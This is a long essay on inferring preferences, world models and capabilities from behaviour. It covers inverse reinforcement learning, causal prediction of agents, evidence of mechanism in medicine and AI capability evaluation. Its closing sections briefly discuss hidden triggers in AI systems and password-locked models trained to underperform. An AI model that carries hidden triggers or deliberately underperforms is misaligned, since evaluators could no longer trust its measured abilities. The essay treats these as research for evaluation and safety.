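A woman who smokes may value smoking more than her health and be acting sensibly on that preference, or she may prefer not to smoke but fail every time she tries to stop. Both explanations predict that she will light the next cigarette. The difference matters to a doctor who can offer a drug that stops the craving, because the woman would have good reason to take it only if she prefers not to smoke.

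Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's preferences by a reward function, R, which gives every action in every situation a score for how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns these preferences into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is the complete list of what she would do:

π = p(R)

The observer knows π and wants to find R. But for any reward function at all, some planner turns it into the behaviour he has observed, so he cannot rule out a single one. Among the explanations that always fit are these:

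- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she always chooses the worst action available.
- All her preferences are the opposite of her real ones, and her planner aims for the lowest score instead of the highest.

Scientists usually dismiss such explanations with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the preferences. Any such program can also produce the woman's behaviour by running the planner on the preferences, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three explanations in the list add only a few instructions to that program,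 so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is about as simple as the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the first three. They point out that it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including how much more thinking of an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality vary this much, an explanation that includes them must contain information that is not in the behaviour.

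The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as changing a sign have short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so this dependence is still a partial objection to their claim, but it doesn't help an observer who doesn't already know which language favours the truth. Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "green" had the same problem in choosing a vocabulary.

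Another objection is that the shortest description of everything the woman would do probably mentions her goals and habits of thought, which account for so much of her behaviour at once, rather than listing her actions one by one. The explanation that she wants nothing would then contain her real goals without calling them goals, and an observer who had the program might be able to find them. This is a good reply to the first three explanations, and it casts doubt on the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the fourth explanation. A program that looks for the highest score is about as short as one that looks for the lowest, so any small difference in length would probably come from the language the program is written in rather than from anything about her.

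Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Requiring an explanation to run quickly as well does not exclude the first, because its planner can ignore the preferences and produce the behaviour directly. Requiring the planner and the preferences to be about equally complicated would exclude the first three, but a critic could get around this by using one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest.

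The most natural reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible choice. A common one in computer science is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much they value each:

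probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)

This assumption excludes the fourth explanation and lets an observer calculate preferences from choices. It works well when mistakes are random. But if the smoker lights up 95% of the times she could, the formula implies that she strongly prefers smoking, even if she has paid for three courses to help her stop. That conclusion is wrong if she makes the same mistake every time. Under a weaker assumption, for example that people make fewer mistakes when they are calm and have time to think, the observer would give more weight to the courses and less to the cigarettes.

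The choice of assumption matters to anyone who acts on the woman's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever a helper does, there is some set of preferences under which his result is at least half as bad as the worst any helper could produce. Every set of preferences fits her behaviour, so he cannot rule that one out by watching her. He can still predict what she will do, because the policy already specifies it.

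### Two world models that recommend opposite treatments

Real observers know what a person or system does only in the situations they have seen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far this knowledge extends to a new situation. Three assumptions make the prediction easier. The AI system has a world model, which represents what causes what. It chooses the action with the best expected result according to this model. The model is also "grounded" in the environment where the observers watched the system, meaning that it is right about the effects of every action there. The observers see the actions, the circumstances and the results, but not the model.

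In one example, a system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Each patient's blood pressure level is either 0 or 1. A hidden factor, which might include fitness and attitudes to health, divides the patients into five equally common types.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
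| 5 | 0 | No | No |

A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prescribes B. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who were already at that level. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at level 1, so two world models can both fit the whole table but predict different responses for these types. In the first model, A works for none of the three at level 1, and B works for types 3 and 5. In the second, A works for all three and B for none.

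| Share of patients who recover | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first model will keep prescribing B, while a system with the second will switch to A. The observers cannot tell which model the system has, even with records of a million patients, because both models predict the same records.

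The records still limit how large the difference between the treatments can be. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. B works for both types and A for only one, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. The other 60% could all recover on A and not on B, or the reverse, so they could change B's advantage by −0.6 to 0.6. With the second drug, B's advantage over A is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues state this as two minimum values, −0.4 for B's advantage over A and −0.8 for A's advantage over B. Both are negative, so either treatment could be better according to the system's model. Without any observations, both values would have been −1, so watching the system narrowed the range, but not enough to predict its choice.

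### When observers can rule out a choice

Observers can be sure that the system will not choose A if B's advantage is above zero in every world model that fits the records. Let q be the share of patients who were already at level 1, and let a and b be the shares of those patients who recover on A and on B. In this simple case the condition is:

q(b − a) > 1 − q

The left side is B's advantage among patients whose response the observers have seen, and the right side is the largest disadvantage B could have among the others. In the example, B works for all the patients at level 1 and A for half of them, so b − a is 0.5. The condition then requires q to be more than two thirds, but q is only 40%. Even if B worked for all these patients and A for none, more than half of all patients would have to be at level 1 already. Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version of this condition and show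 that it is exact, meaning that if it fails for every pair of actions, each action is the best one under some world model that fits the records.

B did twice as well as A among patients at level 1, but that is a reason for the system to choose B only if the other patients would respond in the same way when a drug brought them to that level. This assumption would be reasonable if nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, but in both models here, the patient's type affects both. A doctor could wrongly make the same assumption about real patients if those who naturally have one level of blood pressure are also fitter than the rest.

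Observers can therefore improve their predictions by learning what causes what, or by watching the system in more than one environment. If they had also seen a grounded system treat patients on the second drug, they would know which treatment it prefers for those patients. Bellot and colleagues show that observations in several environments generally give narrower ranges than observations in one.

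Weaker assumptions make the ranges wider. If the system's beliefs can differ slightly from the facts, the two minimum values fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also have learned to pursue something slightly different from recovery. If its own measure counts at least 90% of recoveries at level 1 as successes, the values are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observers know nothing about how its goal relates to recovery, both values return to −1. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem then comes back, because the observers no longer know what the system is trying to achieve.

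Suppose the observers know only that whatever determines blood pressure has changed, and not what the system takes the change to be. It might move types 1 and 4 to level 0 and the other three types to level 1. Nobody has observed any type at the level it would then have, so B's advantage could be anything from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that after an unspecified change like this, observers cannot rule out any choice, whatever the records contain.

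Knowing more about the change narrows the possibilities somewhat. If the observers and the system both know that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, compared with 40% of the old ones, B's advantage among level-1 patients cannot be below about −0.55. A's advantage among them could still be as low as −1, so neither treatment can be ruled out.

Some questions about the world model remain open even in the original environment. By one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if she would have done equally well had she belonged to another group, such as a different ethnicity. Nobody can observe the same patient in both groups. Bellot and colleagues show that the records always fit both a model in which the decision is perfectly fair and one in which it is very unfair. Harm is easier to limit. Suppose B harms a patient if she would have recovered on A but does not recover on B. Then B can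 harm at most 40% of patients in the original environment, because only 40% recover on A.

### What the four results have in common

All four results rely on a rival explanation that fits everything observers have seen but differs on something they haven't seen. A machine may have a hidden counter, a system may have an untested trigger, a woman's preferences may be reversed, and patients may respond differently to a second drug. Because such a rival exists, observers cannot be certain without making assumptions, but the rival may still be very unlikely.

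If observers know how common the rival disposition is, they can calculate the probability that a system has it. Suppose that 1% of similar systems have a trigger that affects one input in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, 10,000 random tests without a failure lower the probability that a system has the trigger from 1% to only 0.91%. After 300,000 such tests, it falls to 0.05%. A tester could reasonably rely on the second figure, although it doesn't prove that the trigger is absent. But the 1% has to come from experience with similar systems, and there may be no good estimate for a new kind of system.

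The results differ in how much further observation would help. More random tests will eventually expose a rare trigger if it is among the inputs the tests draw from, and a long enough experiment will identify a machine with a known limit on its number of states. More records from the original clinic would not narrow the range for the two treatments, but a trial that gave patients the second drug could settle which treatment is better for them. No amount of observation will separate people's preferences from their mistakes unless the observer assumes something about those mistakes.

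## What knowledge of the mechanism adds, and when it misleads

A trial would show whether treatment A or treatment B works better for patients who also take the second drug, but a doctor who knew how the treatments worked might not need one. If she knew that blood pressure makes no difference to how either treatment acts, she could reject both world models and expect the same recovery rates as before. Doctors and philosophers still disagree about how far to trust such knowledge, as the Empiricists and Rationalists did.

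### Evidence of association and evidence of mechanism

Evidence of association shows that two things go together, as when people who take a drug recover more often than similar people who don't. Evidence of mechanism concerns the parts and processes through which one thing produces the other. It can come from experiments on cells or animals, from scans and autopsies, or from well-tested theory. Clinical studies can also provide it, as Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018) explain in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*. For example, a trial showing that a drug lowers cholesterol supports one step in a mechanism by which the drug might prevent heart attacks.

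Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that causal claims in medicine depend on both kinds of evidence. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing that A causes B normally requires establishing two things:

- A and B are correlated, even among people who are alike in other relevant ways.
- Some mechanism links A to B and can account for the correlation.

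The argument for the thesis is that a correlation between A and B can have many explanations. It may be due to chance, B may cause A, or a confounder (a third factor linked to both) may be responsible. If A causes B, there must be a mechanism leading from A to B, but the other explanations don't require one. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the example of mobile phones. The International Agency for Research on Cancer found that, in two large studies, the heaviest users had higher rates of certain cancers. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency neither concluded that phones were the cause nor ruled it out.

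The thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, but not knowledge of how it works. Its word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as harm caused by a failure to treat, where no process leads from the cause to the effect.

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that Gordon Guyatt and colleagues launched in 1992, gives mechanisms a much smaller role. Its supporters rank evidence in hierarchies, typically with reviews of randomised trials at the top, followed by single randomised trials and then observational studies. Reasoning from physiology comes at or near the bottom. *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (Williamson, 2021) notes that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine still ranked it last.

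Randomisation is the main reason for this order. If investigators randomly assign enough patients to treatment or control, any given confounder will probably be about equally common in both groups, even one nobody has thought of. A trial can therefore show that a treatment works without anyone knowing how, as Wilde (2023) explains in *The EBM+ movement*.

The philosopher John Worrall objects that random assignment may be likely to balance each factor but unlikely to balance all of them. If there are 100 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a serious imbalance, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical test of a trial's result already allows for differences that random assignment would produce. But it does show why a single surprising trial is weak evidence.

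### Why prediction needs less than treatment

Predicting an illness from a sign requires only a stable association between them, such as the one between REM sleep behaviour disorder and Parkinson's disease. But a drug that stopped people with the sleep disorder from moving at night would not necessarily protect them from Parkinson's, because the movements may only be an effect of the underlying damage.

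Someone who wants to treat a sign therefore has to distinguish two probabilities:

P(illness | the sign is absent)

P(illness | someone has removed the sign)

Records of untreated patients can be used to predict who will become ill. They can be used to predict the effect of removing an early sign only if the sign helps to cause the illness and removing it has no other relevant effect. The Russo–Williamson thesis, which holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation, therefore matters more for treatment than for prognosis. It also matters for prediction under new conditions. For example, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients only because hospitals sent those with asthma to intensive care, so a prediction based on that pattern could fail if hospitals stopped doing so.

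Knowledge of mechanisms can also help doctors find better signs. About 5% of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a dangerous allergic reaction, and in 2002 doctors still thought it impossible to tell in advance who would. Researchers knew that several similar reactions involve proteins that display fragments of drugs to the immune system. Parkkinen and colleagues explain how this led the researchers to look at the genes for these proteins, where they found a variant, HLA-B*5701, that susceptible patients carried. In a trial published in 2008, doctors confirmed the reaction by a skin test in 2.7% of unscreened patients and in none of those screened for the variant. But only about half of carriers who took the drug had a confirmed reaction. Knowing the mechanism helped researchers find the variant, but they needed evidence of association to know how well it predicted the reaction.

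### Childbed fever in Vienna

In the 1840s, Vienna's main hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students worked in one and midwives in the other. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic and 2.8% in the midwives'. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant in the doctors' clinic, made everyone there wash their hands in a chlorine solution from May 1847. In 1848, about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic.

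Semmelweis had a mechanism in mind, although Webb (2018) writes in *Rationalism, Empiricism, and Evidence-Based Medicine* that he could offer none. A colleague had died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same changes as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined, whereas the midwives did no autopsies. He was right that the doctors carried the particles on their hands, but he did not know that the particles contained living bacteria. According to Webb, his colleagues rejected his findings because they conflicted with the science of the day.

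Many of Semmelweis's colleagues blamed something in the air, and some disliked the suggestion that they had killed their patients. He did not publish a full account until 1861. The missing explanation was therefore only one reason they resisted.

The Semmelweis case seems to count against waiting for a mechanism before acting. Williamson distinguishes between establishing a causal claim and acting on it as a precaution, which can be reasonable much earlier when the action has little downside. On his view, doctors could have washed their hands while still doubting Semmelweis's explanation. The distinction is sensible, but the Vienna figures justified more than a precaution. Admission on alternate days made the two groups of women roughly comparable, and deaths fell sharply in the clinic where doctors began washing their hands. Bad air could hardly explain both that fall and the clinic's higher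 death rate beforehand.

This is consistent with the thesis, because evidence that rules out the other explanations of a correlation is also evidence that some mechanism exists. Semmelweis's colleagues were wrong to demand an acceptable account of how the mechanism worked.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, patients who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely than others to die suddenly. Such beats can also develop into a fatal rhythm. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed them. Nobody knew whether this saved lives, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial states, and the trial tested whether it did.

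Patients first tried the drugs. The investigators then randomised only those whose premature beats the drugs had suppressed, giving some the drug that had worked and others a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

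After an average of ten months, the drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Premature beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed the beats, but suppressing them did not prevent deaths. The beats may have been largely a sign of heart damage. The drugs also slow electrical signals in heart muscle, which can set off a fatal rhythm where the muscle is scarred or short of blood. The investigators found that the drugs were killing patients before anyone could explain exactly how.

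Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who defends evidence-based medicine, uses the case to argue that trials should outrank reasoning about mechanisms. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that doctors had never properly examined the evidence for the mechanism, and that there was little reason to think fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames the influence of drug companies, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts.

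Parkkinen and colleagues are right that the weak link was visible beforehand. But a careful review of the mechanism would have shown only that the benefit was unproven, and probably not that the drugs would more than double the death rate. Howick's conclusion therefore holds for this case, even if his opponents are right about how doctors went wrong.

### When evidence of mechanism should outweigh a trial

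Some newborns cannot get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature. A treatment called ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to their blood outside the body. Early observations suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood how it worked. They still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson agrees with Worrall that the trials were arguably unnecessary.

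The largest trial, which British doctors published in 1996, gives this argument only partial support. Of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO, 32% died, compared with 59% of the 92 assigned to ordinary care. The treatment clearly worked, but it raised survival by 27 percentage points rather than 60. The babies in this trial had a wider range of conditions, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Still, knowing the mechanism could have justified using ECMO without showing how many lives it would save.

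Evidence of mechanism can also justify rejecting a trial's result. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a deliberately absurd randomised trial in which someone prayed in 2000 for half of a group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Patients in the prayer group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Almost nobody would conclude that the prayers had worked, because we know of no mechanism by which prayer could change the past.

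One can express this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a significant result has an 80% chance of occurring if the prayers work and a 5% chance if they do not, a likelihood ratio of 16. If the probability that they work was one in a million before the trial, it is about one in 62,500 afterwards. Williamson thinks one could object that the starting probability is subjective. He prefers to say that established science rules out a mechanism and so blocks the inference. But deciding that science rules something out also takes judgement, and the calculation has the advantage of showing how much more evidence would be needed to change one's mind.

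### Genetic support for new drugs

Most drugs act on a particular protein. If people who inherit an unusual version of the gene for that protein have a higher or lower risk of a disease, a drug that alters the protein may affect the disease too. The disease cannot have caused the genetic difference, because people inherit their genes before they fall ill. The link is therefore evidence about one part of the mechanism, the protein, though it may not show how that part works.

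Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this evidence is worth. They collected 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from drug companies' programmes since 2000, and 81,939 links between genes and diseases or other traits. They counted a pair as having genetic support if the gene for the target was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. This was true of 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. They then calculated, for programmes that had reached trials in people:

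relative success = P(launch | genetic support) / P(launch | no genetic support)

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to end in approval as those without it. About 10% of all programmes that start trials in people are approved, so this corresponds to roughly 9% without genetic support and 24% with it. Genetic support therefore helps in choosing between programmes, but about three quarters of the supported ones still fail.

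Relative success was 3.7 when the support came from Mendelian diseases, which usually result from a fault in a single gene. Most other support came from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find places where variants are linked to a disease. Several genes often lie near such a place, and it is unclear which one matters. Relative success rose with researchers' confidence that they had the right gene, but depended little on the size of the variant's effect on the disease. This suggests that the benefit comes from identifying part of the mechanism, not just from a strong association.

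The 2024 estimate does not directly show what would happen if companies chose drug targets by their genetic support, because researchers discovered most of that support after the drug programmes had begun. However, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that Mendelian evidence predicted later successes. The 2024 estimate is also hard to reproduce because it relies on a commercial database, according to *ct-validation*, a paper that presents an open tool for such comparisons.

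Linking a gene to a disease also falls far short of showing how to make a drug for it. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues report that marketed drugs act on the products of four of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence. Genome-wide studies had linked 862 genes to the disease, but only three without Mendelian evidence were targets of marketed drugs. The analysis also did not account for whether a variant made its gene more or less active, so a target-disease pair could count as supported even if the drug changed the protein's activity in the wrong direction.

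### Carrying a result from one population to another

After the heart trial, guidelines warned against flecainide and similar drugs for many patients who had never had a heart attack. Two later reviews, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argue that these warnings went beyond the evidence. Everyone in the trial had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, so its results could not show whether the drugs were dangerous in hearts with other kinds of damage.

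To apply a result to new patients, an investigator has to reason in three steps:

1. The treatment causes the effect in the population where investigators studied it.
2. The new population is similar in every way that matters to the effect.
3. The treatment therefore causes the effect in the new population too.

The second step is the difficult one because it depends on what makes two cases similar, a question Galen put to the Empiricists. The painkiller benoxaprofen did well in trials, but older patients cleared it from their bodies more slowly, and some died of liver or kidney failure. Anyone who knew how the body removes the drug would have had reason to worry about age and to ignore differences such as eye colour.

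Some supporters of evidence-based medicine think this worry is exaggerated. Mark Petticrew and Iain Chalmers propose assuming that results from good trials in varied populations apply elsewhere unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright answers that this default is a bet, not evidence, as Wilde reports. The default seems reasonable for a nearby hospital with similar patients and care. It is much less reasonable when applying results from rats to people, and much of what scientists know about poisons comes from animals.

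In 2008 the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a method for inferring effects in humans from effects in animals, which he called comparative process tracing. The investigator first works out the mechanism in the animal. For a carcinogen, this might mean finding which enzymes break it down, what they turn it into, and how the product damages DNA. The investigator then compares the animal with humans at the stages where they are most likely to differ. The more alike they are at those stages, the stronger the inference.

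Knowing the mechanism can change a conclusion, as IARC's assessments show. Williamson describes d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats. The damage to their kidneys depends on a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not conclude that d-limonene causes cancer in people. There were no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, which forms when things burn. But researchers knew in detail how it causes cancer in animals and had excellent evidence that the mechanism is similar in humans, so the agency classified it as a human carcinogen.

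Steel saw that the method seemed circular. To know that rats and people are alike in every way that matters, an investigator would apparently already have to know how the chemical acts in people. But then she could work out whether it causes cancer in people without studying rats.

He answers that if she has good reason to think two species are alike at most stages, she need only compare the others. If any earlier difference could affect the result only by changing how much of a harmful product reaches the DNA, she can check that one late stage by measuring the product, without examining the earlier stages.

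This avoids the circle, but she still has to decide which stages are likely to differ. She usually relies on experience with other chemicals and species, so the comparison is only as reliable as that experience. IARC's assessments of DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, show how such a judgement can go wrong. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP caused cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating for humans because the tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise by a process that did not matter in people. By 2011 researchers had found other routes to cancer, some of them relevant to people, and IARC raised the rating again.

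An investigator also has to look for masks, which are processes that counteract a mechanism and hide its effect. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol damaged rabbits' arteries, and he had evidence that humans had the same mechanism. But rats that ate cholesterol did not develop the disease, which suggested that some animals had another process that counteracted the mechanism. If humans had that process too, rabbits would have been a poor guide to human disease, even though both species shared the harmful mechanism.

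Investigators do not always need to trace a mechanism in detail. Francesco Guala argues that they can leave large parts of it unexamined if they have good reason to think these parts work the same way in both settings. His example is a laboratory study of auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Incomplete mechanisms and tidy stories

Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that this advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. Parkkinen and colleagues accept that this and similar cases, many of which Howick collected, show the danger of trusting a mechanism because it sounds plausible. They reply that nobody had properly checked the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

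The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks that accounts of mechanisms leave out other processes that may interfere, but often give "an illusion of a complete, often linear, narrative". A long chain of steps is also uncertain even when each step is well supported. If a drug has to work through five independent steps, and doctors are 90% sure of each, they should be only 59% sure of the whole chain. They should be even less sure that the drug helps patients overall, because it may also do harm by some other route. Checking each step more carefully could raise the 59%, but it would not reveal a route nobody had thought of.

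Alex Broadbent accepts that discovering mechanisms is a good aim for research but thinks it is a poor method of finding causes. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), he contrasts a "mechanistic stance", on which epidemiologists must identify the mechanism before inferring a cause, with a "black box stance", on which they can infer a cause without identifying the mechanism. The Russo–Williamson thesis falls between the two, because it requires evidence that a mechanism exists but not that anyone identify it.

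Howick offers aspirin and general anaesthesia as counterexamples to the thesis, since doctors accepted both before knowing how they worked. Williamson answers that good clinical studies can meet both of the thesis's requirements at once. If several large trials agree, and investigators can rule out chance, bias and other explanations, some mechanism must connect the treatment with the effect. He adds that studies are rarely good enough for this.

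This reply works, but it makes the thesis less demanding than it first appears, because a supporter of trials could accept it and still never study what happens inside a patient. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the thesis is ambiguous about what sort of evidence it requires and how much, and that only its weaker versions are worth supporting. Other philosophers hold that a causal claim needs at least one of the two kinds of evidence, but does not need both.

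The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about cases where the trials are small, conflicting, missing, or from a different population. Ignoring good evidence of mechanism in these cases wastes information. But the heart drugs show that such evidence cannot safely replace a trial that doctors can carry out, especially when the treatment could kill.

### Evidential Pluralism and the charge of bias

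Williamson and others have developed the thesis into Evidential Pluralism, the view that reviewers should assess studies of mechanisms alongside studies of association. Critics fear that this would bring back the bias that evidence-based medicine was meant to remove. Weighing many kinds of evidence requires judgement at every step, which leaves more room for manipulation than a rule such as "approve the drug after two successful trials". Howick also thinks that drug companies would welcome the change, because it could let them win approval by showing that a drug affects something like premature heartbeats. More recently, American regulators gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab largely on evidence of mechanism, and its manufacturer later abandoned it.

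Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) reply in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that ranking "mechanistic studies" below trials is a category error. Such studies can have many designs, including randomised trials, and reviewers can check each design for its own kinds of bias. They also point out that Evidential Pluralism allows reviewers to call a treatment effective only if they are confident that further research will not overturn the conclusion. Aducanumab would probably have failed this standard, because its two main trials disagreed about whether it slowed patients' decline.

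Their main argument is that different kinds of study tend to go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is good evidence. Suppose 20% of trials of a useless treatment wrongly favour it, as do 20% of studies of its mechanism. If the errors are independent, a trial and a mechanistic study will both favour it only 4% of the time. But if one company designs or selects all the studies, the figure could be close to 20%. Jones and colleagues note that industry funds mechanistic studies less often than trials, which reduces this risk. On Holman's account, however, drug companies were largely responsible for the decision to judge the heart drugs by their effect on premature beats, so companies can influence evidence about mechanisms too.

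Jones and colleagues also use IARC as a model of how reviewers can limit their own discretion. Separate groups of experts assess the human, animal and mechanistic studies, and a fixed table converts their judgements into an overall rating. Anyone can submit studies, and outsiders can observe the meetings. The agency has completed more than a thousand evaluations, so the procedure is workable. But IARC assesses possible causes of cancer, not treatments that a company hopes to sell, and Williamson found very few examples of reviewers assessing treatments in a similar way.

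The defence's main example is a review of rules requiring face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. An influential review of randomised trials had found that masks made little or no difference to the spread of infection. Trofimov and Williamson added other evidence, including observational studies of infection rates, laboratory work on how long the virus survives in the air, and a study of 109,999 Americans in which local rules were associated with a threefold increase in mask-wearing. They concluded that the rules were effective.

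Jones and colleagues go too far in calling reliance on the trials alone cherry-picking, since a reviewer who decides in advance to include only trials has not chosen them for their results. The example shows that a broader review can reach a firmer conclusion, but not that the conclusion is less biased. Trofimov and Williamson also helped write the defence, and their review was a demonstration without a systematic search for studies. A better test would be to give several independent teams the same evidence about a treatment and compare their conclusions with the result of a large trial that none of them had seen.

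## Behavioural and internal evidence about AI systems

An investigator can test an AI model in ways that no doctor could test a patient. She can make identical copies, give each a different task, and start every test from the same state, which is the reset that Moore's experimenter needed. The model's developers also know at least part of its training history and can read every number inside it.

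A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on huge amounts of text until it predicts the next word well, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nobody writes the rules that the network ends up following. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these rules from the weights and the network's internal activity, but they have explained only a small part of any large model. The old dispute about hidden causes has therefore returned in an odd form, because researchers can now see the causes but can't explain most of them.

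### What it is for a model to have a capability

AI researchers usually call a capacity a "capability". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to define the term so that a lucky success or an unlucky failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capability. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in bad light even though he has the ability. He may also succeed without it, if he has memorised which vases are genuine, or if he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be shabbier.

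A language model's test scores can understate or overstate its ability. Scores can rise sharply when the prompt (the text an investigator gives the model) includes a few worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, and BERT, an earlier model, did well on a test of logical inference mostly by using rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance dropped when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer.

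Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, this holds reliably:

if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.

The "if" clause replaces the condition "if they try", which we would use for people, with one that doesn't assume a model has intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test of this condition for addition. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing "+" with "plus" should not. A model that has been told to answer 57 to everything fails the test, so the investigator discards its answer. She then measures how often the model is right in the remaining answers.

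The definition also needs a boundary between the model and its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin take the model to be the core network and treat the prompt, the method of choosing words and any content filter as background conditions. A filter that blocked every harmful answer would therefore mask a harmful capability without removing it. A habit of refusing that training built into the weights is more like the modulator inside Batfink. On this definition, a model with such a habit still has the capability if some other prompt reliably brings it out.

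A model that always gives the correct sum plus one would expose a weakness in the behavioural test. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when the wording changes, so it meets the test's criterion for trying to add. Because every answer is wrong, it would be judged unable to add, yet it almost certainly works out the sum on the way to its answer. Harding and Sharadin could reply that "adding and then adding one" explains the outputs better, so the model was never attempting plain addition. That is right, but the verdict then depends on which explanation is best, and they concede that behaviour alone will not always settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too, because a consistent mistake and a different aim can produce the same answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that in such cases an investigator may have to look inside the model.

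A negative verdict is also provisional, since nobody can try every set of background conditions. Searching for conditions that bring out a capability is called elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the usual distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering a model can bring out, and absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. But training can also bring out latent capabilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made models that performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, then trained them further without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance, far fewer than one would expect a model to need to learn the skill from scratch. A similar comparison with beginners would have helped in the case of the rooks.

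### Measuring abilities and propensities

Capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, according to Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, and most tests of AI systems do not measure dispositions at all. An engineer measures a glass's fragility by finding the force that breaks it. The equivalent for arithmetic would be to find how success falls as the numbers get longer or the steps multiply. For a propensity such as dishonesty, it would be to find how the behaviour changes with the incentives. In both cases the investigator wants a curve:

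P(behaviour | features of the context, the system)

A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of questions, averaging over whatever contexts its designers included. Red-teaming, in which people search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, samples the worst contexts they can find. Voudouris and colleagues accept that red-teaming reveals danger, but it does not show how readily the behaviour would occur in other contexts.

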